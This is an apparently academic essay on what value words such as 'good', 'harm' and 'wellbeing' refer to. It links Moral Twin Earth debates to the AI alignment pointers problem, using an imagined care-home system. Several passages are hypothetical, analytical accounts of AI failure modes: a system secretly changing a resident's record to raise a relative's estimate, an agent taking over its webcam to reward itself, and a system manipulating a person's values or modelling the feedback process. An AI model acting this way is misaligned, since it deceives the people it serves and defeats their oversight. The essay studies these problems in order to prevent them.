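None of these theories makes her report part of her wellbeing. Under hedonism, she would be just as well off if nobody had asked her. Under a desire theory, her desire to hear from her son helps to constitute her wellbeing, since the calls would matter less if she didn't want them. But her statement about that desire doesn't, and whether she gets what she wants depends on who is on the phone. The view that comes closest to making reports constitutive is that wellbeing is a person's own favourable judgement of her life. Even on that view, the note in her file would only be evidence of her judgement.

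The report reading of "well" is therefore not a version of any of the three theories. The theories differ on how closely honest records would match wellbeing. If hedonism is true and every resident sincerely says how she feels, the match will be close. On the other two theories, the deceived resident's file is misleading even though everyone who contributed to it was honest about her mood.

Each theory has a standard difficulty. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than experience, though they may just distrust the machine. Against desire theories, Parfit imagined someone who meets an ill stranger on a train and wants the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers but the person never hears of it, the person's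 own life hardly seems to have gone better. Defenders of objective lists have to explain how something can benefit a person who has no interest in it. A care home could also use such a list as an excuse to override what residents say they want.

The difficulty with "wellbeing" is that the word has several candidate properties. If people's use of it does not select one of them, a model's use will not either. The choice between them matters for the resident with the impostor on the phone, but it matters less in ordinary cases. A resident in pain that she wants to be rid of is worse off according to hedonism, desire theories and almost any objective-list theory, so "she is well" is false whichever property the word picks out.

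### Injury, loss and harm

The descriptive part of "harm" covers injuries, illnesses and losses, and the evaluative part is that these are bad for the person who suffers them. Either part can occur without the other. A surgeon who replaces a resident's hip cuts through muscle, removes bone and leaves her sore for weeks, but has probably not harmed her overall. The carer who imitates the son causes no injury a doctor could find, yet some people would say he harms her.

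A common account of harm joins the two parts through a comparison. An event e harms a person if

W(her life without e) − W(her life with e) > 0,

where W is how well her life goes. The account needs repair, because a thief who takes a purse that someone else would have stolen a minute later leaves the owner no worse off than she would have been. Still, it shows how disputes about wellbeing carry over to harm. On hedonism, the Sunday calls benefit the resident. On a desire theory, her son isn't phoning either way, so the calls harm her only if she also wants not to be deceived and this matters more to her than the comfort she gets. On an objective list, one has to weigh her pleasure against the loss of the truth.

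Doctors who bled their patients knew they were cutting them and drawing blood, but wrongly thought the patients were better off, mostly because they had false beliefs about what bleeding did. Many disputes about harm also rest on false beliefs about causes, and better information would end them. Injuries also leave traces that depend little on anyone's moral opinions, such as hospital admissions and death certificates. On a causal theory of reference, these traces can help connect "harm" to the world, at least for the descriptive part of its meaning. It is harder to say what the corresponding traces would be for "good", which has no fixed descriptive part.

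### Boyd's theory of "good"

Richard Boyd thought that "good" refers in the way scientific terms do. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), he proposed that a term refers to a property, roughly, if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. The property then "regulates" the use of the term. These mechanisms include procedures for recognising easy cases, the teaching of roughly true beliefs, and deference to people who know more. Speakers don't need a correct definition to refer to the property. On this view, Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

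Boyd proposes that the property that regulates "good" is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including health, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. These tend to occur together because, in moderation, they support one another. A resident who eats with friends may eat better, and may then be strong enough to decide when to get up. Social arrangements such as mutual respect and access to education also help hold the cluster together. Boyd calls the cluster homeostatic, by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady. On his account, an action is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or the arrangements that sustain them.

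Boyd holds that people find out by observation which needs belong in the cluster, and he counts introspection and trained, sympathetic judgements about other people as observation. A resident's statement about how she feels is then data that further inquiry could correct. The cluster also has vague edges, and Boyd accepts that some moral questions may have no answer. The deceived resident, who has most of the goods but not a real relationship with her son, may be an example.

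Boyd considers the objection that, since many people in the sixteenth century believed in the divine right of kings, the wellbeing of kings and aristocrats may have regulated talk of "rights". According to Eklund's (2012) summary in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, Boyd replies that facts about human wellbeing in general regulated moral language despite this widespread error. Eklund thinks this may be reasonable speculation about what happened, but points out that it gives no reason to rule out that something else could have regulated the same words.

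### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built an argument on that possibility in a series of papers beginning in 1991. They imagined Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" to reason about wellbeing, treat what is "good" as especially important in deciding what to do, and usually act accordingly. But suppose people on Earth apply "good" to whatever produces the most happiness overall, while Twin Earthlings apply it to whatever they could will as a universal law.

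1. If Boyd's theory is true, "good" refers in each community to the property that causally regulates its use there.
2. Different properties regulate its use in the two communities, although the word has the same practical role in both.
3. So if Boyd's theory is true, "good" refers to different properties in the two communities. When an Earthling says that it is good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not, they do not contradict each other and may both be right.
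4. But they do disagree, and about the same thing.
5. So Boyd's theory is false of "good".

The fourth premise rests on an intuition, and we have the opposite intuition about "water". If Oscar's double calls XYZ "water" and Oscar says it is not water, they have nothing to argue about once they know the chemistry. *Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow 2024) varies the moral case to show where the intuition comes from. Aliens who called an action "right" only if it raised their heart rate, and who expected "obligatory" actions to build muscle, would seem to be talking about exercise. Twin Earthlings seem to be talking about morality because of the role the word "right" plays in their lives.

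One reply is that Boyd's theory doesn't imply what Horgan and Timmons say it does. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, stresses that for Boyd a community refers to goodness only if its use of "good" lets it learn more about goodness. Suppose the two communities go on reasoning, without bias or luck. If their views converge, one property was probably regulating both uses, and the theory fits the intuition. If they never converge, something else must differ, such as the word's role, the truth of their starting beliefs or the reliability of their methods. Väyrynen argues that it is then no longer clear that both communities are talking about the same thing.

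Other critics accept that the story produces the intuition but deny that it shows anything about reference. Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement depends on people's attitudes, so two people can disagree even if their words mean different things and their claims are compatible. Janice Dowell argues that ordinary speakers are not competent to judge whether words in a hypothetical language mean the same as their own. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuitions, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. David Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that the story stops being convincing when it is told in detail.

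These replies are less effective against cases that involve only one person. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu describes an astronaut who wakes with a head injury and judges that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. An alien nurse explains that the astronaut came from one of two planets. On one, aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and everyone agrees that one should push the man. On the other, treating people as ends regulates them, and everyone agrees that one should not. The nurse then reports that the astronaut came from the first. If "right" worked like "water", this news should settle that pushing the man is right, but it doesn't seem to. Someone who learned in the same way that XYZ regulated "water" on their home planet would accept that water is XYZ.

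In Sinhababu's second case, racist and sexist hierarchies turn out to be the strongest long-run influences on moral language. A causal theory seems to imply that racism would then be right. A defender of Boyd could answer, following Väyrynen, that such influences are distortions and don't count. But calling them distortions assumes that goodness is something else, and facts about causes alone don't justify that assumption.

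In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) takes this as a reason to change the theory while still holding that "good" refers. People defer to chemists about what water is, but they revise their views about goodness through moral argument, so "good" should refer to a moral kind and not a natural one. Actions with little in common scientifically could belong to the same moral kind, and two communities that respond to different natural properties could still mean the same thing by "good". This fits the astronaut's reaction well. It also means that working out what "good" refers to requires some moral philosophy.

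### Magnets and roles

"Good" could also refer to the same property on both planets if some properties are easier to refer to than others. Dunaway and McPherson (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, argue that certain properties are "reference magnets". In theories of this kind, a word refers to the property that best combines fit with how people use the word and eliteness, which is roughly how far the property marks a real division in the world. If goodness is highly elite, "good" can refer to it in both communities even if another property would fit one community's use better.

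In the care home example, at the rates given earlier, 76 of 100 residents were comfortable and had the entry "comfortable" before the new manager arrived, and 10 were in pain and had a different entry. If a system classified residents only by their entries, its classifications would match being recorded as comfortable in all 100 cases and being comfortable in only 86. If fit alone determined reference, its concept would refer to being recorded as comfortable. A defender of magnetism could say that it refers to comfort anyway, because being recorded as comfortable is a hodgepodge that depends on the habits of particular carers.

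The claim that moral properties are elite in the required sense is a large assumption. Dunaway and McPherson offer an alternative for readers who dislike it, which is that moral words only seem stable and this appearance needs debunking. *Magnetism and Practical Terms* adds that if several morally relevant properties are equally elite, some people's "right" may refer to a different one from other people's.

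Role-based theories of "ought" and "good" don't need reference magnets. Ralph Wedgwood and others have argued that a normative concept's role in reasoning about what to do determines what it refers to. *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2021) discusses a general form of this thesis, which Eklund named Referential Normativity. It holds that two predicates with the same normative role have the same reference because they share that role. If it is true, humans and intelligent spiders with nothing else in common could disagree about what is right, as long as their words for "right" guided action in the same way.

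Eklund asks what follows if another community's "ought" could have the same role as ours but be true of different actions. Suppose its members are about to sacrifice a child for the greater good. We tell them that they ought not to do it. They agree, since they know what our word means, but reply that in their sense of the word they ought to. Everything they say is true, but we may feel that they are missing something. Either there is a further question about which "ought" to follow, which neither language seems able to express, or there isn't, and normative questions matter less than people thought. If such a community is impossible, causal theories like Boyd's are false, because they allow for one.

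Schroeter and Schroeter reject the thesis because a concept's role seems to contain too little to fix its reference. The role consists of links to motivation, emotion and action, while the reference is supposed to be a specific property that some actions have and others lack. Any general method for assigning references would have to explain how those links determine that property, and the references it assigns would have to help explain how people reason. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams tries to explain how the reference of the concept of moral wrongness is fixed, using a general theory of interpretation together with assumptions about what is right and wrong. As in Sayre-McCord's account, the reference then depends partly on moral truths.

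### Values without a property, and values as social objects

Expressivists avoid the problem by denying that the function of "good" is to refer to a property. They hold that calling something good expresses approval of it or a plan to pursue it. Horgan and Timmons offered their argument in support of a view of this kind. The view explains why Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree: they have opposed attitudes to the same act. Its main difficulty, which Sayre-McCord notes, is explaining why people use moral language so much like factual language, for example by calling moral claims true and drawing inferences from them. Merli suggests a compromise in which moral judgements describe natural properties and only the last "ought" before action is expressive.

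If expressivism is right, a model's "good" doesn't refer to a property, but this isn't a defect of the model, because human uses of "good" don't either. A model might, however, use the word without the approval it normally expresses, as a system does if it writes "it would be good to call a doctor" but would never act on that sentence.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that language models already grasp moral concepts. They describe values such as fairness as social objects, which exist only through a history of people talking, judging and acting. In their account, the concept of fairness consists of its connections with effort, reward and impartiality, and a child who says "That's unfair!" draws on those connections. People work out what values are mainly through language, so a model trained on enough text has access to the values themselves. On this view,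 training a model to give approved answers removes some of the moral outlooks it has learned and leaves those of its developers.

On this view, the world reading and the report reading nearly coincide for fairness, because what people say about fairness helps make it what it is. Pock and colleagues admit that the text is a partial record. It leaves out much of what cultures with strong oral traditions think, and it reflects the injustices of the societies that produced it. Those injustices are a problem for the theory as well as the data. If values are whatever a society has made them, it is hard to say what was mistaken about a society that approved of slavery. Pock and colleagues can reply that the slaves and critics who objected are also part of the value's history. But this shows only that members of the society disagreed, and doesn't explain why the critics were right.

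The view is much less plausible for pain, because a resident's pain doesn't depend on a history of people discussing it.

### What a model's "good" would refer to

If role fixes reference for "good" or "ought", the missing external factor matters less for those words than for "harm" and "pain", but it matters which role does so. Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism, on which "right" picks out whatever best fits the role that rightness has in folk morality, the largely tacit theory behind people's moral judgements. Much of that theory is implicit in what people write, so a model could learn the role from text. In Referential Normativity the role is practical, and a model that predicts text need not use the word in that role. A model that only completes sentences containing "ought" does not act on them. The care-home system comes closer because it changes care plans based on its judgements,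 though whether this counts as deliberation is debatable.

*Problems for moral twin earth arguments* (Gert 2006) suggests an intermediate position on "harm". Sean Holland had used the Moral Twin Earth argument against response-dependent accounts of moral value, which hold that value, somewhat like colour, depends on how people respond to things. Gert argues that the argument fails for more basic notions such as harm and benefit. If harm is response-dependent, then people's responses are part of what makes something harmful, and text contains plenty of evidence about them. That evidence can still be missing or false in a given case. For example, the resident who hides her pain from the carer responds to it by lying awake, but nobody records this.

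On Boyd's theory, what the model's "good" refers to depends on what regulates the model's use of the word. Pretraining gradually makes that use truer of what people call good, which favours the report reading. But Boyd counts teaching and deference among the mechanisms that connect a word to its referent, and text is a way of teaching. If human needs regulate what people write about goodness, then through that text they also regulate the model's use. As with the care notes, though, training corrects the model only towards what people write.

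A corpus also mixes the writings of many communities. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* describes a hypothetical person who moves between Earth and a planet where a different property regulates the use of "ought". On a causal theory, he could end up with two concepts that feel like one, and make a simple reasoning error by combining them without being able to notice the mistake. If different properties regulate the use of "good" in different parts of a corpus, a model trained on all of it might be in a similar position.

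The choice of theory also affects how we should describe a system that has gone wrong. Suppose the care-home system treats good records as the best reason for doing anything, and calls whatever improves them "good". If practical role fixes reference, its "good" refers to goodness and it has a false belief about what is good, as a miser does. If causal regulation fixes reference and records regulate its concept, its "good" refers to good records and its belief is true. It would treat the residents the same way in either case, but an argument that it is wrong about what is good would contradict its beliefs only on the first account.

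## What is the pointers problem in AI alignment?

Suppose a woman whose mother lives in the care home wants the system there to keep her mother comfortable. She cannot observe her mother's comfort and has to infer it from phone calls, visits and letters, so it is a latent variable in her model of the world, as it is in the system's. The pointers problem is how a designer can specify what her variable corresponds to, in the world or in the system's model of it, so that the system has the goal she has in mind. This raises the question of reference again, but about the concepts of the person the system should help.

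### Wanting what one cannot observe

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, sets the problem out for an idealised agent that stands in for a person. The agent's beliefs form a causal model, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)],

where X is the set of all variables in the model, u(X) is how good the agent considers the world to be when the variables have those values, E is the average over everything the agent thinks possible, and do(a) means that the agent brings a about. Real people are less orderly than this, but the argument is stronger for the simplification, because the problem arises even for an agent with no biases and no conflicting wishes.

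The agent observes few of these variables. Trees, cars and other people appear in its model, but it infers them from light and sound. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video. Yet u depends mostly on variables the agent doesn't observe. The daughter values her mother's comfort, and a letter matters to her mainly as evidence of that comfort.

The daughter's behaviour, however, can depend only on her estimates. At the rates given earlier for the period before the new manager arrived, the chance that the resident is comfortable is 76/86, or 88 per cent, if the entry reads "comfortable", and 4/14, or 29 per cent, if it reads anything else. A system that maximised the daughter's estimate could therefore raise it from 29 to 88 per cent by secretly changing the entry. She would object if she found out, because she wants her mother to actually be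 comfortable.

People also value things they never estimate. If utility is a sum, u(X) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only X₃, the agent needs to compare only f₃(X₃) across its options. Wentworth's example is a random person in Mumbai, whose happiness someone can value without ever thinking about that person. So we can't infer from someone's choices how much they value things those choices don't affect. People can also fail to get what they value without ever finding out. For example, they might pay to have their names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that is leaving the solar system, and a technician might remove the plaque just before launch.

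In Wentworth's main example, an AI learns the wrong lesson from honest answers. It shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that people want mass graves kept out of the news. The person judged the pictures reasonably each time, but the AI has learned to improve the person's estimate of the world rather than the world itself.

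One could ask the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of their results. Wentworth points out that this works only if the person can predict what the actions would do. She may not have time to think through every consequence, or she may have false beliefs about how the world works. Her model of the world may also not include the action, just as a medieval physician's model would not have included genetic engineering.

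### When the variable matches nothing

Having the AI maximise u(X) at the true values of the variables, instead of at the person's estimates, could solve the problem only if those true values exist. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world determines how happy they are. Wentworth concludes that values are functions defined inside a person's model, and that asking whether the world itself satisfies them can be a type error.

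If an AI uses a person's model of the world to help her, it inherits her mistakes and predicts badly, but a better model may not contain the variables her utility depends on. The pointers problem, as Wentworth defines it, is to find which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to say what "correspond" means.

Many latent variables do seem to correspond to something in the world. The concept of a tree fits a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others. In his later work on natural latents, Wentworth tries to specify when different minds would pick out the same patterns. The concept of pain probably also fits a real pattern, but it is less clear whether "dignity" and "a good life" do.

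A reviewer of Wentworth's post objects that people don't have fixed models. Because they learn, they already give some weight to many hypotheses about what the world contains. The reviewer proposes that utility depends on a loose core model, and that each hypothesis comes with a mapping ι from its own states to states of the core. The value of a state s is then r(ι(s)), where r is the utility defined on the core. This explains how the daughter could still care about her mother's comfort after learning some neuroscience. It works less well for ghosts, because if the core model includes them, every hypothesis has to map onto that model, including the true one.

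### Demski's five problems

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, found that people discussing Wentworth's post had different problems in mind, and distinguished five. All five stem from Goodhart's law, the tendency of an approximate measure of value to stop tracking value once something optimises it hard.

The problem of amplified values arises because people can't fully work out what their own values imply. The daughter could compare two care plans, but not two plans for every care home in the country. She would want the system to act on the judgement she would reach with more time and knowledge, but that judgement is hard to define. Some researchers define it as the verdict of a debate between AI systems with a human judge. Another proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, uses what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had grown up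 longer together.

A designer can't write out the daughter's values in full. Demski's compressed pointer problem is to find a short specification, such as "do what helps her", that leads a system to learn the rest in the right way. Such a system can share her aims before it has learned what they are, as a new carer might.

Even unlimited observation of the daughter may not reveal her values, which is a problem of identifiability. The same choices fit both a woman who wants her mother to be comfortable and plans sensibly, and a woman who wants her mother to suffer and plans as badly as possible. Stuart Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such reversals. Theorems that recover an agent's utility function from its choices don't help much in practice. Leonard Savage's theorem, for instance, requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of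 outcomes to states of the world, including combinations that could never occur.

Ontology mismatch would remain even if someone gave the system a perfect description of the daughter's beliefs and values, because the description might refer to things that the system's model doesn't contain. Demski thinks this is Wentworth's main subject, mixed with some of the problem of amplified values.

The last of the five is wireheading and manipulation. In the easy form, an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. Designers can avoid this, at least in theory, by having the AI judge each plan with its present utility function, which assigns no value to a tampered reward. In the hard form, the AI has correctly learned to satisfy human values and finds that those values are easy to change. The care-home system could persuade the daughter that old people need little company, and then satisfy her completely.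 If it serves only her current values, it has no incentive to manipulate her, but its goal shifts whenever she changes her mind. Armstrong proposes that the AI ignore its influence on her values when it plans. Demski replies that it would then plan as if she couldn't be persuaded, even though what it tells her can still influence her.

### Depression and the better estimate

Demski's main example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about depression as a hidden condition that causes symptoms such as poor sleep, tiredness and low mood. Many psychologists think there is no such hidden cause, only a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. For five symptoms, a model that links every pair needs ten links, while a model with one hidden variable behind them all needs five. The smaller model may be easier to use even if the hidden variable doesn't exist, so an agent could adopt it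 for convenience and then come to care about the variable.

Suppose people could think of depression only as a hidden condition and wanted to be rid of it. Their AI models all the links between symptoms but has no variable for depression. Its detailed model should make it more helpful than an AI that shared the human model. But it might adopt the goal of convincing people that their depression was gone, because its model does include their beliefs about depression. It could also fall back on the human model and give worse treatment.

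Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski is wary of this, because there may be no good translation, and an AI should not plough ahead with the least bad one. Demski starts instead from what the person would want. In the person's own model, depression is real and the AI's judgements are more or less accurate about it. If D is the true level of depression according to that model, the person wants to be justified in believing that

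the AI's estimate is strongly and robustly correlated with D.

The correlation between the AI's estimate and the person's own estimate is a much worse target. Suppose the daughter judges correctly whether her mother is depressed 70 per cent of the time, the system does so 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will then agree in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of cases. If she trained the system to agree with her every time, it would be right only 70 per cent of the time. Training for agreement would remove most of what made the system useful, and would also reward it for influencing her opinion.

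The daughter can know all this, since having a concept of depression doesn't commit her to thinking she is the best judge of it. Demski imagines a psychiatrist with further degrees in philosophy and psychology and a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed over their own. An AI could earn trust the same way, by giving people reasons they accept for thinking it tracks what they care about.

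The demand corresponds to the world reading, and agreement with the person's estimate to a version of the report reading. But the daughter must still judge whether the system tracks her mother's condition, and she could be wrong. A system that had learned to sound like a Nobel laureate might convince her without meeting the demand. Demski proposes that people also examine an AI's design for signs that it is trying to fool them. The definition doesn't establish whether they could recognise these signs in practice.

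Demski also revises the ghost example, which is too easy because a person who learns that there are no ghosts can simply stop worrying about them. In the revised version, someone has built a whole morality around keeping ancestral ghosts happy, and explains honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in those terms. On learning the truth, this person might keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop every value that depended on ghosts and live for pleasure and dancing, or go through the values one by one and ask which would have made sense anyway. An AI might correctly predict the person's reaction, but the person might not trust that reaction and might want help thinking it through. One commenter on the post doubts that real people are this vulnerable, because most of a person's values, such as protecting a family, don't depend on any single belief of this kind.

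### Corridors, diamonds and souls

The same mismatch can occur inside one agent when it changes its mind about what the world contains, as de Blanc showed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). One example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of reward signals or sensory inputs, which would survive the switch to a new model, because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy for those.

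De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into a state of the old one, using a map φ. If U gives the utility of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the utility of a new state s. An algorithm searches for φ, and for a second map in the other direction, such that each model can stand in for the other in predicting the effects of the agent's actions and what the agent will observe.

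In the test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. After ten runs, the best map the program found matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

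This case is favourable because the two models are nearly the same and the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If it had wanted the third of the four places, the same map would give the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Those utilities are defensible, but so are others, and the agent could not decide between them from anything it sees. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

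*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses a related puzzle that removes the difficulty of describing human values. The task is to specify a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. The goal is precise because Arbital, the wiki that hosts the puzzle, defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that the task is still hard because the designers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if they do, they may not know how the program's model of the world represents it.

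The page illustrates the second difficulty with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs. The designers understand what the explanations predict, such as the next webcam image, but they have no general way to identify which parts of an explanation represent diamonds. They could reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, but the agent would then take over the webcam and show itself those pictures.

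To illustrate the first difficulty, the page describes a version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. Its designers can write a function that counts diamonds in any such universe. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, so its simplest explanation is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer.

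A commenter on the page objects that the problem comes from how the example is set up, because nobody would build a real system by writing a definition into its model of physics. A system that learned from experience what a programmer was could keep learning as its model of physics improved. Putnam's account of "water" supports the objection. On that account, the word kept referring to the same thing when chemists discovered what water was. If an AI's concept of carbon worked the same way, discovering protons would change its beliefs about carbon but not its goal.

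Borderline cases would remain. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon for its purposes. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts as people, still has to decide which parts matter. The answer depends on values as well as facts, so a purely structural map between two models could not supply it.

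*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (Jozdien, 2024) gives the example of an eighteenth-century altruist who is wondering whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. One could explain that "soul" doesn't pick out what he cares about and discuss theories of moral status, but he might walk away within a minute. One could instead answer yes or no, based on what he is trying to find out. If he wants to know whether a pig's suffering matters, "yes" may lead him to the right decision about eating meat, but it will mislead him if he then asks whether the pig can be damned.

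An AI might be in this position with "wellbeing". The altruist doesn't know his concept is defective, and some of our own concepts might look as odd to a better-informed mind. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines people in the AI's place, serving ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one scenario, people may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters near colonies, so they set up anteater farms to have more to kill. In a third, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, and finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. The comparison applies to an AI whose concepts are far beyond ours, but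 a model that learned its concepts from human writing may be much closer to us than we are to ants.

### Inferring values from someone with different concepts

Ontology mismatch also affects attempts to learn what people value by watching them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's goals from her actions. The usual method assumes that the person understands her situation correctly. If someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is stands in one while waiting for the traffic lights, an observer who assumes she knows may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

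The team tested this with simulated people in three mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and blue blocks in the way. Some squares of the blocks were a lighter blue, and people could walk through these "notches". Some simulated people used the notches, while others treated every block as solid. In two of the mazes, the pink goal could be reached only through a notch, so people who preferred pink but didn't understand notches went to the yellow goal instead.

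One algorithm inferred only what each person wanted, and confidently concluded that these people preferred yellow because they had gone there more often. A second algorithm also inferred whether each person understood notches, and it correctly concluded that these people preferred pink. The two algorithms performed about equally well on people who understood notches. Rane and colleagues also gave the task to 100 human participants. In the difficult case, 70 per cent identified the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. The participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the second algorithm's and at 0.76 with the first's, though each correlation is based on only four cases.

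The care-home system could make the first algorithm's mistake and conclude that a resident prefers to be alone, when she stays in her room every evening because nobody has told her that the lounge is open. The study is good evidence that an algorithm can make such errors confidently. But it covers an easy form of mismatch. The notches existed, the algorithm's model included them, and the researchers told it that a person might fail to understand the notches but nothing else. A person who cares about ghosts or souls has a concept that the observer's model lacks, and the second algorithm cannot represent it.

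*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a similar idea to ratings. In its example, raters approved of a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball, because on video the hand seemed to be holding the ball. If the designers know that the raters believed this, they can treat the approval as approval of holding, not of hovering. In the paper's model, a person gives a weight to each feature she cares about, and R lists these weights. A course of events has a true value of λ · R, where λ lists the features it actually has, but she rates it at ε · R, where ε lists the features she believes it has.

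Suppose an inspector cares about residents' comfort and company. After reading their files, she gives 3 points to a resident she believes is comfortable but alone, so ε = (1, 0), and 5 to a resident she believes has both, so ε = (1, 1). Comfort must then be worth 3 to her and company 2. If the second resident was actually in pain, that resident's situation was worth only 2, and a system that treated her rating as the value of that situation would have learned to reproduce it as if it were worth 5. If the inspector had believed that every resident had both, her ratings would have shown only that the two together were worth 5. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the inspector's beliefs about the files vary enough to span every combination of features that can really occur.

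The method requires the designers to know what the inspector believes. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a model with different features, as long as a linear translation can turn its features into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained one. They still assume that every course of events has a definite amount of each feature. This is reasonable for company and probably for comfort, but it excludes the problem with ghosts, which is that the feature may not correspond to anything in the world.

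### Cameras and the missing external factor

The pointers problem and the problem of the missing external factor both concern a link that a concept's internal role doesn't supply. The pointers problem involves two such links, one from the daughter's concept of comfort to her mother's condition and one from the system's concepts to the daughter's. In two-factor theory, the first link is the external factor of the daughter's concept, which is whatever relates it to comfort. A designer who can name this link still doesn't know which property the concept refers to, or whether there is one. There probably isn't one for "ghost", and psychologists disagree about whether there is one for "depression".

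The theory helps less with the second link. If a model can borrow reference from the people whose text it learned from, its word "comfortable" already refers to what the daughter means by it. But the system's plans depend on variables in its own model, so the designer still has to find the variable, or combination of variables, that matches what the daughter cares about.

The comparison fails on one point, because Wentworth's agent can see and hear, unlike a model trained only on text, and still faces the pointers problem. If the home put a camera in every bedroom, the system would have better evidence about the residents, but it would still have to infer whether an apparent smile showed pleasure or was a grimace. If it aimed at good pictures, it could manipulate what the cameras showed, as AIXI does with its webcam. A model trained only on text may even have less ontology mismatch than a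 robot that worked out its own categories from video, because the text uses people's categories.

Since language models handle ordinary English well, a designer may be able to identify the right concept by telling the system to keep residents comfortable, but the instruction doesn't ensure that the system's actions serve that concept. In the discussion of the 2021 post, Demski observes that feedback on a system's outputs can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to model the process that produces the feedback. The two systems get the same approval as long as the daughter judges her mother's condition correctly, but the one that models her opinion gets more when she is wrong.

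## Would different minds form the same concepts of value?

The pointers problem would be much easier if the care-home system and the daughter already divided the world in the same way. There is some reason to hope they do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the things a word might refer to before they hear it. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done most to develop, is that the world contains patterns any capable learner would find. If so, the system's and the daughter's concepts of comfort might refer to the same thing because both had found the same pattern. The hypothesis is related to reference magnetism, but it concerns which concepts minds form, not what their words refer to.

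### Natural latents

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Call the first 500 flips X₁ and the other 500 X₂, and let Λ be the bias, meaning the coin's long-run share of heads. Nobody observes Λ, so it is a latent variable. It is a natural latent over the two halves if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

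Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ, measured in bits. Mediation holds because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half of the flips from the first. Someone who doesn't know the bias would learn a lot, since 300 heads in the first half make about 300 in the second likely. Redundancy holds approximately, once the bias is rounded, because either half alone gives nearly the same estimate. For example, 300 heads in 500 flips give an estimate of 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

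Other variables fail one condition or the other. The bias together with the result of the seventh flip mediates between the halves, but nobody could recover the seventh flip from the second half. Whether the coin favours heads is usually clear from either half, but it doesn't mediate, because the first half is also evidence of how strongly the coin favours heads.

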